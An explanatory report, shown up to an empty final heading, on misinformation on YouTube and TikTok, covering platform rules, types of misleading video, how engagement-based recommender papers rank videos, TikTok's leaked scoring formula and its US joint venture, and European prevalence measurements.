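# Misinformation on video platforms: engagement-based ranking, credibility labels and the monitoring of rule-breaking videos

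## Video platforms, misinformation and the rules against it

A video platform is a website or app where members of the public can upload videos and software chooses what to show each viewer. YouTube, which belongs to Google, developed around longer videos that people search for or click on. TikTok's main screen plays short videos one after another. *A Platform ‘Weaponized’* (Barrett and Hendrix, 2022), a New York University study of YouTube, cites the company's own count of more than two billion users, who watch over a billion hours a day. Most of them want music, recipes or help with a repair, but many also come for news, medical advice and politics, where a false video can do damage.

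Both platforms order videos mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement consists of recorded clicks, watch time, likes, comments, shares and return visits. Watching a false video to the end produces the same record as watching an accurate one, so engagement data don't show whether a video is accurate. Platforms therefore have to add any measures against misinformation separately.

### How a video reaches a viewer

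YouTube gives creators a report on how viewers found each video, and its categories are a reasonable guide to the ways people reach videos on the platform. "Browse features" covers the home page and the feed of channels a viewer subscribes to. "Suggested videos" are the ones YouTube offers beside or after the current video. The Shorts feed is a scrolling feed of short vertical videos. The report also lists search, channel pages, playlists, notifications and external sites (links from elsewhere on the web).

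These routes differ in who chooses the video. A person who types “measles vaccine” into the search box chooses the subject, but YouTube decides which of the matching videos comes first. A subscriber has already chosen the channel. In a group chat, the person who posts the link chooses the video. On the home page, YouTube offers a set of videos the viewer didn't ask for, and the viewer chooses among them. Suggested videos work in much the same way, except that the next one starts by itself when autoplay is on.

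Short-video feeds play videos without requiring a click. TikTok's For You feed starts a video, and the viewer either watches or swipes. *A Survey of Information Disorder on Video-Sharing Platforms* (Li, Ai and Hassan, 2025) contrasts this passive scrolling with the deliberate searching common on long-form sites, and points out that TikTok videos have no titles. Viewers have little to judge a video by before it starts.

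The platform's choice therefore matters most in the feeds, which have also accounted for much of the viewing. Barrett and Hendrix attribute 70% of all time spent on YouTube to recommendations. That figure dates from 2018, before Shorts existed, so it is better treated as historical than current.

The other routes serve people who are already looking. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Barrett and Hendrix that he worried less about unwitting viewers than about a small number of extremists who know what they want and find it by search or subscription. Kate Starbird, who studies online rumours at the University of Washington, repeatedly found YouTube links in conversations on other platforms about elections and mass shootings. Changing the home page does little about either. The routes are also partly separate inside YouTube's systems. YouTube's Rene Ritchie told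 creators, Search Engine Journal reported, that watch time from one route mainly affects recommendations on that route. Home page recommendations depend on how long people watch after clicking there. On this account, many visitors arriving from an outside link should not do much to lift a video on the home page.

### False videos, borderline videos and videos that break the rules

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not its maker intends to deceive. YouTube uses the word in this broad sense, which includes deliberate deception, or disinformation. Violative content is content that breaks a platform's published rules. Misinformation and violative content overlap only in part, because YouTube and TikTok ban false content only when it threatens serious harm.

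YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* prohibit videos that pose a “serious risk of egregious harm”, such as those that give viewers the wrong voting date. To break YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy*, a video must also contradict the local health authority's guidance. YouTube bans videos that falsely claim juicing has better results than chemotherapy against cancer. It has let videos arguing that the earth is flat stay up, although they are also false, and added an information panel that links to a reference source on the topic.

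Borderline content comes close to breaking the rules without doing so. YouTube leaves it online but limits how much its systems recommend it. Outsiders have trouble telling where borderline content begins, and Barrett and Hendrix complained that the company had not readily shared specific examples.

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general, reproduces the guidelines that took effect in September 2025. They sorted misinformation into three lists: not allowed, ineligible for the For You feed, and allowed. TikTok removed misinformation that could cause "significant" harm, such as death, serious injury, trauma, large-scale property damage or the undermining of basic institutions. If the likely harm was only "moderate", TikTok left the video on the platform but kept it out of the For You feed.

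Two of TikTok's examples show how fine the distinction can be. A video that presented footage of a past crisis as recent was not allowed, while one that showed a concert crowd and called it a political protest was only ineligible for the feed. Both use genuine footage with a false description, but they differ in what might happen if people believe them. TikTok applied the same distinction to medicine, banning videos that promoted unproven treatments that may kill and making those that promoted false cures for the common cold ineligible for the feed. Unverified claims about a crisis were also ineligible, so this category included some videos that would turn out to be true. These examples come from the 2025 text. Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), an entry from a service that tracks changes in terms and conditions, recorded TikTok's notice that a new version would replace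 that text on 24 September 2026.

Whether a claim breaks the rules can also depend on its context and on when it is judged. YouTube may leave up a false statement about vaccines if it occurs in a campaign speech or a parliamentary debate, or if a creator is describing a personal experience. YouTube has also retired its separate COVID-19 rules, citing the reduced burden of the disease, so a video that once broke them may now be allowed even though it is no more accurate than before.

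The removal of a video does not prove that it was false. In April 2026, TikTok removed a video in which a staff member of the British fact-checking charity Full Fact gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok had classed the video as "violent and criminal behaviour", according to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026). Even when TikTok removes a video for misinformation, the stated ground can be only that the video is incompatible with its terms and conditions. TikTok gave this ground for one such removal in *Statement of reason details* (2026), an entry in the European Union's public database of moderation decisions.

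### Seven ways a video can mislead

The rules sort videos by harm, while researchers more often sort them by technique. Many researchers use a list of seven types that Claire Wardle drew up at First Draft, an organisation that worked with newsrooms on false content online. First Draft published the list in February 2017 as an alternative to the catch-all term "fake news". First Draft's *Understanding Information disorder* explains each type with cases from elections and breaking news, and Li and colleagues adapt the types to video.

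| Type | How it misleads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satire or parody | Viewers take a joke for a report | Partisan pages combined a satirical site's joke, that Emmanuel Macron felt dirty after touching poor people's hands, with real footage of him wiping his hands |
| False connection | The title or thumbnail does not match the video | A thumbnail promises a plane crash that never comes |
| Misleading content | True material, selected or framed to distort | An edited interview leaves out the speaker's main qualification |
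| False context | Genuine footage with the wrong date, place or story | A real clip of one faulty voting machine circulated in 2018 as evidence of targeted fraud |
| Imposter content | The video borrows a name or authority it has no right to | An actor in a white coat poses as a hospital doctor |
| Manipulated content | Someone has altered genuine footage | A slowed-down speech made the American politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk |
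| Fabricated content | The whole scene is an invention | A computer-generated eagle snatches a baby in a park; the clip drew over 40 million views before the hoax came out |

Wardle defines misinformation more narrowly than the platforms do, as false content that people share without realising it is false. She adds a third term, malinformation, for genuine material that someone shares in order to harm, such as leaked emails. The distinction between misinformation and disinformation matters for assigning blame, but it is less useful for sorting videos, since a hoax changes from disinformation to misinformation as soon as someone who believes it passes it on.

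The types also overlap in practice. A clickbait video, for instance, tends to combine a false connection with misleading content. Of the 296 papers that Li and colleagues reviewed, 289 dealt with more than one type. Nearly half of the papers study YouTube's long-form videos and only 27% study short ones, so there is less research on the feeds where viewers have the least choice over what they watch.

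Comparing the list with the platforms' rules shows which techniques are most likely to escape removal. Wardle observes that much of the problem comes from genuine material presented in a misleading context. YouTube's rule against doctored footage requires a serious risk of harm and, generally, more manipulation than taking a clip out of context. TikTok's 2025 guidelines keep selectively quoted scientific data, a textbook case of misleading content, out of the feed but allow it to stay on the platform.

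### What a platform can do

YouTube describes its approach as the “4 Rs”. It removes content that violates its policies, reduces recommendations of borderline content, raises authoritative sources for news and information, and rewards trusted creators. Labels and demonetisation, the withdrawal of advertising income, complete the usual set of responses, which work in different ways. Removal makes a video unavailable, while reducing recommendations, also called demotion, limits its reach. Raising authoritative sources increases the reach of competing videos. A label leaves the video in place but is meant to change how viewers interpret it, and demonetisation reduces what its maker earns.

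Demotion works only on the routes to a video that the platform controls. Viewers can still reach a video that YouTube no longer recommends through a subscription or a link on another site. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, wrote in February 2022 that the company was exploring ways to stop other platforms' users from embedding links to such videos. TikTok may also make videos that are ineligible for the feed harder to find in search.

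Labels fit awkwardly into the scheme. YouTube's 2019 post *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* counts information panels among the ways of raising authoritative voices. A panel puts a reference source in front of the viewer, but it does not by itself change a video's rank in the recommendations, and a misleading video can carry one and keep spreading.

The fourth R concerns money. In 2022, a creator could apply to YouTube's Partner Program after reaching 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year. Accepted creators typically received up to 55% of the advertising revenue from their videos. They could also earn from Super Chat, which lets live-stream viewers pay to keep their comments at the top of the chat. YouTube could refuse an applicant, but the thresholds measured only a channel's audience.

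### Viewing pays, and checking costs

YouTube's business interests conflict with its rules against misinformation. As long as a video carries advertising, more viewing means more money for YouTube and the creator, whether the video is true or false. The ranking system also relies on viewing data, which YouTube gets free from every visit. In a January 2022 interview quoted by Barrett and Hendrix, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that companies maximise revenue by maximising engagement, and maximise engagement by maximising outrage. He was making an argument about social media companies in general, not reporting a measurement of what does well on YouTube.

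YouTube's reply is that very little money can be at stake. In its 2019 post, the company said that borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of what people watched in the United States, and that meditation videos had more daily watch time than borderline content and harmful misinformation combined. If that is right, demoting such videos loses YouTube almost no advertising revenue. But the figure depends on YouTube's own definition of borderline content and covers only one country. In the same post, YouTube concedes the main point about ranking, that for news, science and history the quality of information matters “much more than engagement”.

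In 2019, YouTube described how it judged the quality of videos. Outside evaluators, up to nine per video, rated videos against public guidelines. Certified experts handled the harder subjects, so doctors assessed claims about medical treatments. YouTube then used machine-learning models to extend the evaluators' consensus to hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day, but the models still depended on human judgements that YouTube had to commission.

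Some of those judgements are hard to make. Wardle recalls being at a loss when an engineer at a large technology company asked her to define "misleading". To decide whether a clipped quotation misleads, a checker has to find the original, identify the part used in the video and work out whether the cut changed its meaning. Software now does part of this work. TikTok uses AI models to extract specific claims from videos, and it keeps a record of claims that its fact-checking partners have already examined. An old rumour in a new video should therefore be fairly easy to catch. A new claim still goes to specialist moderators or fact-checkers, which takes time. Under the 2025 guidelines, a video stayed out of the For You feed while fact-checkers reviewed it, so an accurate report of a breaking crisis could miss the hours when people most wanted to see it.

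## How watching behaviour becomes a ranking

When a viewer opens YouTube's home page, the recommender has to choose a small set of videos from a library of billions almost instantly. It works from records of what viewers did with earlier videos, and YouTube's engineers have explained in a series of papers how they turn those records into a ranking. TikTok has published far less, and the most detailed account of its scoring comes from a leaked document.

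### The four stages

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, a paper written mostly by Google engineers, describe how a large video recommender typically works:

1. Candidate generation picks a short list from the whole library.
2. A prediction model estimates how the viewer would respond to each video on the list, such as the chance of a click and the watch time after a click.
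3. Ranking combines these estimates into one score per video and sorts the list by score.
4. Re-ranking adjusts the order for other aims, such as variety.

A video that misses the short list cannot reach the viewer through recommendations, however well it would have scored. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube list of a few hundred videos. Several algorithms filled it. One selected videos on the same topic as the current one, and another selected videos that people often watched with it. An accurate video about vaccines could therefore bring a false one onto the list because the topics match or because the two share an audience.

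Engineers can check the second stage's predictions against logs of what viewers did, such as whether they clicked. The third stage requires a judgement about how much weight to give a like relative to a minute of watching, and the logs can't show which weight is right. Someone has to set it or choose a goal from which a computer can calculate it, and YouTube has changed its method several times.

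### Watch time in 2016

Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described a system that ranked videos mainly by expected watch time. Ranking by clicks alone favoured videos with deceptive titles and thumbnails, even when people soon stopped watching.

To estimate watch time, the engineers adapted logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no event. An impression is one showing of a video to one viewer. Ordinary logistic regression would learn the odds of a click, meaning the number of clicked impressions divided by the number of unclicked ones. The 2016 model gave each clicked impression a weight equal to its watch time, while each unclicked impression kept a weight of one. If a video has N impressions and k clicks, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ, the odds become:

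odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

The average watch time per impression is the same sum divided by N. When few impressions lead to a click, N − k is almost the same as N, so the odds are close to the expected watch time. Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and 20 people click, each watching for 300 seconds. The weighted odds are 6,000 / 980, or about 6.1, and the true average is 6 seconds per impression. The error grows with the click rate. At 2% the odds are about 2% too high, and at 20% they are 25% too high. The approximation therefore works much better for a page of thumbnails, most of which a viewer ignores, than for a feed where every video starts automatically.

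Ranking by watch time puts some misleading videos at a disadvantage. If a thumbnail promises a plane crash that never comes, many viewers will leave early and the video will get little credit. But a video about a made-up cancer cure gets as much credit as an oncologist's video if people watch each for ten minutes.

### Engagement and satisfaction in 2019

Three years later, Kumthekar and colleagues started from the observation that a person can click on a video and end up not liking it. Their model, which chose what to recommend after the current video, therefore predicted two groups of behaviour. Engagement objectives covered clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction objectives covered likes, dismissed recommendations and viewers' ratings of recommendations.

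Predicting likes requires partly different information from predicting clicks, and a network that shares all its lower layers can do worse when its tasks have little in common. The engineers gave the model several small sub-networks, called experts, and a separate gate for each prediction that learned how much to use each expert. In live tests on YouTube, a version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and satisfaction in viewer surveys by 3.07%, compared with a smaller model of the older, shared-layer design. Enlarging the older design to use the same amount of computation produced gains of only 0.1% and 1.89%. A better model can therefore improve both engagement and satisfaction.

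The system multiplied the predictions together, with a weight for each. Engineers tuned these weights by hand for the best results on engagement and satisfaction, so the balance between the two was a matter of judgement. The paper does not give the weights.

Kumthekar and colleagues also dealt with position bias in the training data. Viewers click more on videos near the top of a list, partly because the better recommendations are there and partly because of the placement itself, which is the bias. A model trained on the raw clicks would attribute the effect of placement to the video and rank it high again, which would bring it more clicks and create a feedback loop.

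Their remedy was a small side network, the "shallow tower", which received the video's position and the type of device. During training, the model added the side network's output to the main prediction, which reduced how much the main network had to account for position. When ranking new lists, the system treated the position as missing. Engagement rose by 0.24%, whereas feeding the position into the main model had lowered it by 0.07%.

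This correction stops a video from continuing to rank highly just because it was placed well early on by chance, which matters when a false video gets an initial burst of clicks. It doesn't offset the appeal of a false headline that people would click on wherever it appeared, because the main network should still learn that the video attracts clicks. The engineers acknowledged that their data contained other biases, some of them unknown, and that finding them automatically remained an open problem.

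### The Learned Ranking Function

Hand-set formulas become harder to manage as engineers add predictions, because each one adds another weight to tune. YouTube was already using an automated search to find good settings for its formula when Wu and colleagues began their work. They replaced the formula with the Learned Ranking Function, a small neural network of roughly 10,000 parameters that learns how to combine the predictions. It trains continuously on the past few days of viewer behaviour. YouTube launched it first for the suggested videos on the watch page, and later on the home page and in Shorts.

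The new system assumes that a viewer goes down a list from the top. At each video, the viewer may click, leave the list or move on to the next video. The chance of a click is p_clk and the chance of leaving is p_abd, short for abandonment. The system also estimates R_lift, the future reward if the viewer clicks on this video minus the future reward if the viewer leaves the list. Rewards further in the future count for less. It then orders the videos by this score:

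score = p_clk / (p_clk + p_abd) × R_lift

The fraction is the chance that a viewer who either clicks on this video or leaves at it will click. Viewers who move on to the next video don't affect it. A video with a 1% chance of a click and a 1% chance of leaving has the same fraction, one half, as a video with a 10% chance of each. A skip does little harm in this model because the viewer goes on to the next video, whereas a viewer who leaves never sees the rest of the list.

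R_lift is a difference because viewers who leave a list may stay on YouTube. Someone who ignores the suggestions beside a video may go to the home page or search for something else, and may well enjoy what they find. A recommendation is worth only the reward it adds to that. Wu and colleagues tested this by setting the value of leaving to zero. The watch page's own contribution to their satisfaction measure rose by 0.2%, but the contribution from the rest of the site fell, and the measure for YouTube as a whole dropped by 0.46%.

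### An accurate video against a misleading one

In this example, a credible video (A) and a misleading video (B) compete for the top of a list. The numbers are invented to show how the formula works and are not evidence that misleading videos attract more clicks.

| Video | p_clk | p_abd | p_clk / (p_clk + p_abd) | R_lift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, credible | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 6 | 3.00 |
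| B, misleading | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 5 | 3.33 |

B ranks first because viewers click on it twice as often as on A, which outweighs its lower lift per click.

Putting B above A also gives the higher expected reward, which is the system's own measure. With B on top, the viewer clicks on it with probability 0.20, for an expected reward of 0.20 × 5 = 1.00. The viewer moves on to A with probability 0.70, which adds 0.70 × 0.10 × 6 = 0.42, for a total of 1.42. With A on top, A contributes 0.10 × 6 = 0.60 and B contributes 0.80 × 0.20 × 5 = 0.80, for a total of 1.40. Wu and colleagues proved that sorting by the score gives the highest expected reward for a list of any length, provided that viewers behave as the model assumes and there is only one kind of reward.

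The system is working correctly when it ranks B first, because that order has the highest expected reward and accuracy isn't part of the reward. A would take first place if B's lift fell only slightly, from 5 to below 4.5, a drop of just over 10%. Whether viewers' own reactions would ever cause such a drop depends on what the reward measures.

### Constraints on other goals

Wu and colleagues describe the main reward as "user satisfaction on watches". For details, they refer to a similar measure in a 2021 paper by Konstantina Christakopoulou and colleagues, who judged satisfaction from survey answers and used a model to estimate answers for most viewers, who had given none. Viewers' opinions can therefore affect the score, as well as the number of minutes they watch.

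The system also has secondary objectives. It maximises the main reward while keeping each secondary reward above a set minimum. To do this, it calculates a lift for each objective and takes a weighted sum. The main lift has a weight of 1, and the system sets the other weights itself.

The system chooses the weights through a small, continuous experiment. It occasionally moves a randomly chosen candidate to the top of a list and records what the viewer does. For these videos, it measures the correlation between the combined lift and each secondary reward. If a correlation is below the required level, the system raises that objective's weight only as far as necessary, to disturb the main objective as little as possible. Randomly promoted videos make a fairer test than the usual recommendations, which are at the top because the system already ranked them highly.

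With fixed weights, an unrelated improvement could upset the balance between the goals. Wu and colleagues report that one change to the model's architecture shifted a secondary measure by 13.15% before they introduced the constraints and by 1.46% afterwards.

A platform could most naturally protect a goal that competes with satisfaction by making it a secondary objective with a minimum level. A measure of credibility could in principle be one such objective. But the paper does not name YouTube's secondary objectives or give their minimum levels, so they could concern the quality of information or be further measures of engagement.

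The new system produced modest percentage gains. An early version raised YouTube's long-term satisfaction measure by 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%). Adding the model of how viewers go down a list raised it by a further 0.66% (interval 0.60% to 0.72%). The trials, which lasted roughly a week, compared randomly assigned groups of viewers, so they are good evidence that the changes improved YouTube's chosen measure. Wu and colleagues did not report whether the improved rankings contained more or less misinformation.

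### PLUM and the short list

The Learned Ranking Function can only order the candidate videos it receives. YouTube has since changed how it finds some of them. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adapts Gemini, Google's large language model, to recommend videos. By October 2025, YouTube was using it in production to retrieve both long videos and Shorts.

A language model predicts the next token, usually a word or part of a word, in a sequence. To apply this to videos, the engineers give each one a semantic ID, a short series of codes that reflects what the video contains and who watches it. A separate network produces the codes by compressing numerical summaries of the video's content, which can cover its text, images and sound. The first code comes from a set of 2,048 and makes the broadest distinction. The second comes from a set of 1,024 and describes what the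 first missed, and each later set is half the size of the one before. Training also makes the codes more similar for videos that people often watch in the same session or sequence, so two videos can have similar IDs partly because they share an audience.

The model then goes through two rounds of training. The first covers about 260 billion tokens and connects the new codes to the language that Gemini already handles. Half of the examples in this round are viewing histories, which include each video's ID, channel, watch time and the share of the video that the viewer watched. The other half link IDs to titles, descriptions, speech transcripts and other text about the videos.

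In the second round, the model learns to recommend. It receives a viewer's recent history (roughly the last 100 videos in one of the paper's experiments), along with details of the viewer and the current video, and learns to produce the ID of the video that the viewer clicked next. Engineers have written a reward formula that gives each click a value, and clicks with higher values are more likely to enter the training data. All selected clicks have equal weight. For one experiment, He and colleagues say that the selection uses signals of both engagement and satisfaction, but they do not publish the formula.

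When a viewer needs recommendations, PLUM generates several likely IDs and the system looks up the matching videos. Fewer than 5% of the IDs match no video. The matching videos join the candidates from YouTube's other retrieval methods and go on to ranking.

He and colleagues compared PLUM with YouTube's best existing retrieval model. That model stores most of what it has learned in a huge table with an entry for each of millions of videos, which works well for videos with plenty of viewing data. PLUM's recommendations were more varied. It took 2.6 times as many different long videos, and 13 times as many Shorts, to make up 95% of the times YouTube showed PLUM's picks. Viewers also clicked on PLUM's long videos 42% more and its Shorts 33% more. They watched 28% fewer minutes per view of a long video but a larger share of it, which suggests that PLUM was picking shorter videos.

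The effect on YouTube as a whole was much smaller, because PLUM only added candidates to a list that was already good. Compared with the old system using an equally enlarged list, PLUM raised satisfaction by 0.06% and views by 0.80% for long videos, and raised both by 0.39% for Shorts.

PLUM could increase or reduce the spread of misinformation. It brings little-watched videos to more people, and these include careful explanations by small channels as well as rumours that had reached only a small audience. The paper does not examine which of them benefit. PLUM also learns from transcripts, so its training data can include the words of a false claim, and Gemini was presumably trained on a good deal of text about vaccines and elections. A model with that background might be able to recognise some false claims. But PLUM's training target is a valuable click, so if viewers with a certain history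 tend to click on a false video and rate it well, the training pushes PLUM to recommend it to viewers with similar histories.

### TikTok's formula and the American joint venture

TikTok's feed has fewer clicks to learn from, since each video plays automatically. In 2021, the New York Times columnist Ben Smith obtained an internal document that explained the company's recommendation system to employees. His article *How TikTok reads your mind* reported that the algorithm had four main goals: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". Domino Theory's *TikTok finally under new ownership algorithm to be leased from China* gives the document's title as "TikTok Algo 101" and the overarching goal as adding daily active users.

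The document included a simplified formula for scoring a video:

score = P_like × V_like + P_comment × V_comment + E_playtime × V_playtime + P_play × V_play

Each P is the predicted chance that the viewer will take an action such as liking the video or commenting on it, and E_playtime is the expected time the viewer will spend watching. Each V is the value TikTok attached to the corresponding behaviour. According to the document, the actual formula was more complicated but followed the same logic. Wu and colleagues use the same kind of weighted sum as their example of the formulas common elsewhere in the industry.

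The formula has no term for accuracy, and its comment term could raise a video's score because the video is false. Unless TikTok separates comments such as "this is wrong" from the others, a video that provokes many corrections will have a higher P_comment and, if V_comment is positive, a higher score. The leaked version made no such distinction, though the full formula may have.

The 2021 formula is not a reliable description of TikTok today, particularly in the United States. A new joint venture took over the American app in January 2026, after Congress required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to give up control of it or face a ban. ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake. The investment firms Silver Lake and MGX and the software company Oracle are the managing investors, with 45% between them. According to the founding announcement, as published by Silver Lake, the venture would "retrain,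 test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on American user data and keep it in Oracle's cloud.

The American government has since relied on this promise. The Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a legal opinion from July, concluded that federal employees could use the app on their work devices. One of its reasons was that the venture was retraining the algorithm. The evidence for this was a letter of 6 March from the venture's own general counsel. The opinion does not describe any independent test of the algorithm or how far the retraining has progressed.

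Senator Edward Markey had asked for those details in a letter to the venture's president on 29 May. Markey (2026) wrote that the algorithm was still ByteDance's and that the venture used it under licence. He asked whether the retraining covered the whole recommender or only parts of it, whether it used records of viewers' behaviour or only profile data, and when it would finish. He was also sceptical of the other main safeguard, a review of the source code. A Justice Department official had earlier put TikTok's code at two billion lines and cited an Oracle estimate that a review would take three years. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* adds that Oracle can audit what the algorithm does but cannot change how it works on its own authority, or block updates derived from ByteDance's intellectual property.

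Most of this dispute is about Chinese influence, although Markey mentions that critics also feared ByteDance might promote false claims about elections or health. Even a complete retraining would not settle how the feed treats misinformation. In the 2021 formula, new data from American viewers would change the predictions, which are the P and E terms. Retraining need not change the V terms, which express what the company wants from its viewers. The venture has not published its current values or confirmed that it still uses such a formula.

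### Where accuracy could leave a trace

Accuracy can have some effect on any of these systems without being measured directly. If viewers react differently to a video because it is false, that difference can influence the predictions. Surveys and dismissals are the most promising ways to capture it, because both let viewers object to something they have clicked on or might otherwise see again.

How well this works depends on whether viewers notice that they were misled. Somebody who clicked on a video to see a plane crash and saw none knows within minutes that the thumbnail was misleading, and may well give the video a low rating. After enough such ratings, the system should predict less satisfaction and the video's lift should fall. In the example of A and B, a fall of just over 10% was enough to change the order. But somebody who has watched a persuasive video about a false cure may feel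 grateful for it and rate it highly, which would raise B's lift.

Dismissals are also an unreliable sign that a video is false. A viewer may dismiss a false video because they recognise it as false, but also because they have seen it before or the topic bores them. Viewers may also dismiss an accurate report that contradicts their politics. Likes are ambiguous in the same way. This feedback may help the system predict what a particular viewer doesn't want, which can be useful even if it indicates little about which claims are true.

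Survey answers are also scarce. YouTube records every click, but only a small fraction of views lead to a survey response. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) calls the "extreme sparsity" of these signals the central problem in the field. A common solution is to train a model on the answered surveys and use it to estimate the missing answers from viewers' behaviour. This extends a few answers to many videos, but if people who watch a false health video to the end usually say they enjoyed it, the model will estimate high satisfaction for other viewers who do the same, including any who would have complained if asked. The 2026 paper finds that most existing approaches still depend on behaviour as a stand-in for satisfaction, on strong assumptions about cause and effect, or on training with past data.

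The long-term part of YouTube's reward could also lower the scores of misleading videos. If such videos eventually put people off, those viewers might come back less often or enjoy later visits less, which would shrink the reward that follows a click on one. The system can learn this only if the disappointment shows up in the viewing records it trains on, which for the Learned Ranking Function cover the past few days. A patient who finds out months later that a treatment was useless is therefore unlikely to affect the score of the video that recommended it.

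A platform can also add information about accuracy directly. YouTube has used human evaluators to assess the quality of videos and says it recommends borderline content less. The technical papers do not explain where in the pipeline this happens. A quality rating could exclude a video from the short list, serve as an input to the predictions, count as a secondary objective or lower the final score during re-ranking. Wu and colleagues give examples of inputs to the Learned Ranking Function: predictions of behaviour, facts about the viewer such as demographics, and features of the video such as its topic. They do not list a credibility rating, but YouTube may still use one, since these are only examples.

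The formulas therefore cannot show how often a real video like B outranks one like A. That depends on the values of p_clk, p_abd and R_lift for real accurate and misleading videos, and YouTube has not published those values. Outside researchers have to work from what they can observe, mainly public counts of views, likes, comments and shares.

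## Whether misleading videos outperform credible ones

A misleading video can outperform a credible one by getting more views in total, more views or comments relative to its channel's number of followers, more new followers or more advertising income. A channel can lead on one of these measures and trail on another.

The broadest evidence comes from SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically), a European project that estimates what share of widely seen content is misleading and compares the accounts that post it with credible ones. Science Feedback, a non-profit that checks scientific claims, runs the project with a Catalan university and four other partners. Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) covers posts from 17 March to 13 April 2025, and its *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in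 Europe* (March 2026) covers October 2025.

### How SIMODS measures prevalence

The project covers YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, X and LinkedIn in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Researchers asked all six platforms for random samples of posts, but only LinkedIn supplied them. On the other five, they searched for about 100 keywords per language related to the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half of the keywords were neutral, such as "migrants". The rest were ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". The October collection contained about 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views.

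A language model removed off-topic posts, such as celebrity gossip, from a large random subset. The researchers then drew 500 posts per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000. The percentage of sampled posts that are misleading, called exposure-weighted prevalence, therefore approximates misleading posts' share of views rather than their share of uploads.

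Professional fact-checkers judged every post. A second fact-checker independently judged a fifth of them, and the two agreed 85% of the time. To count as misinformation, a post had to state or clearly imply something verifiably false or misleading that might cause public harm. The project then calculated:

prevalence = misinformation / (misinformation + credible + unverifiable)

Unverifiable posts are mostly opinion. The denominator excludes entertainment, so a prevalence of 25% on TikTok does not mean that a quarter of what people watch there is false. The formula also omits abusive posts and posts that feed a misleading narrative without making a false claim. SIMODS calls the latter "borderline", a word YouTube uses differently.

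The choice of keywords probably raises the figures. When the fact-checkers tested the ambiguous and misinformation-related terms, they dropped any whose first 20 results contained no viral misinformation. Half of the final list therefore consists of terms already known to return viral misinformation. A random sample of posts on the same five subjects would probably contain less misinformation.

### Prevalence on the six platforms

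| Platform | Spring 2025 | October 2025 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | about 20% | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) |
| Facebook | about 13% | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) |
| YouTube | about 8% | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) |
| X | about 11% | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) |
| Instagram | about 8% | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) |
| LinkedIn | about 2% | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) |

Health accounted for 43% of the misleading posts in October, and the war in Ukraine for 23%. The most common message in the whole sample was that diet, natural products or folk remedies can treat major diseases. Adding abusive and "borderline" posts to both parts of the formula raises the figures to 43% on TikTok and 27% on YouTube.

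Prevalence on TikTok varied widely between countries. In October, it was about 39% in France and 17% in Spain, and in Poland it was not clearly different from prevalence on YouTube. The TikTok average could have been quite different if it had covered four other countries.

The rise between the two waves is also less certain than the table suggests. Science Feedback's intervals account for sample size and disagreement between fact-checkers, but not for the choice of keywords. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the spring data, repeatedly resampling the keywords as well as the posts. It estimated 20.7% for TikTok (interval 14.8% to 26.9%) and 8.2% for YouTube (5.7% to 11.0%). TikTok's October figure lies within its wider spring interval. YouTube's lies just above its own, but its October interval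 would also be wider if it accounted for the choice of keywords.

Using the same keyword method twice should cancel some of this error, so a real rise remains plausible. But in October the researchers added data from YouTube's and TikTok's official data interfaces, which they had not been able to use in the spring, and some of the rise may come from this addition. The evidence for a gap between the two platforms is stronger, since their spring intervals do not overlap even after the reanalysis.

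### AI-generated material

In October, the fact-checkers also checked the misleading posts for AI-generated images or video, and found them in 24% of those on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube. They judged by eye, so they may have missed the most realistic examples. The AI-generated posts in the sample had about 34 million views in total, 69% of them on TikTok and 23% on YouTube.

More than half of these posts on both platforms were about health. One YouTube channel featured only videos of "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated figure in a white coat with fake diplomas on the wall. In a video with 61,700 views, she told viewers that honey can increase testosterone, a claim with no solid evidence in humans. The video carried no notice that she was AI-generated. The channel had 27,800 subscribers and appeared to earn money from YouTube.

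Across all platforms, only 16.5% of the AI-generated misleading posts had a visible label. Science Feedback breaks this down as 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. These figures must be shares of all the posts, although Science Feedback's wording presents them as rates within each platform. The overall rate couldn't be 16.5% if no platform exceeded 14%, and the three figures add up to 16.7%, almost exactly the overall rate. They would fit, for example, 18 labelled posts out of 109, with 15 on TikTok, two on Facebook and one on YouTube. The rate within TikTok must then be higher than 14%, since only some of the posts came from there. YouTube's is higher than 0.9%, but with so few labelled videos it is hard to say by how much.

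### The misinformation premium

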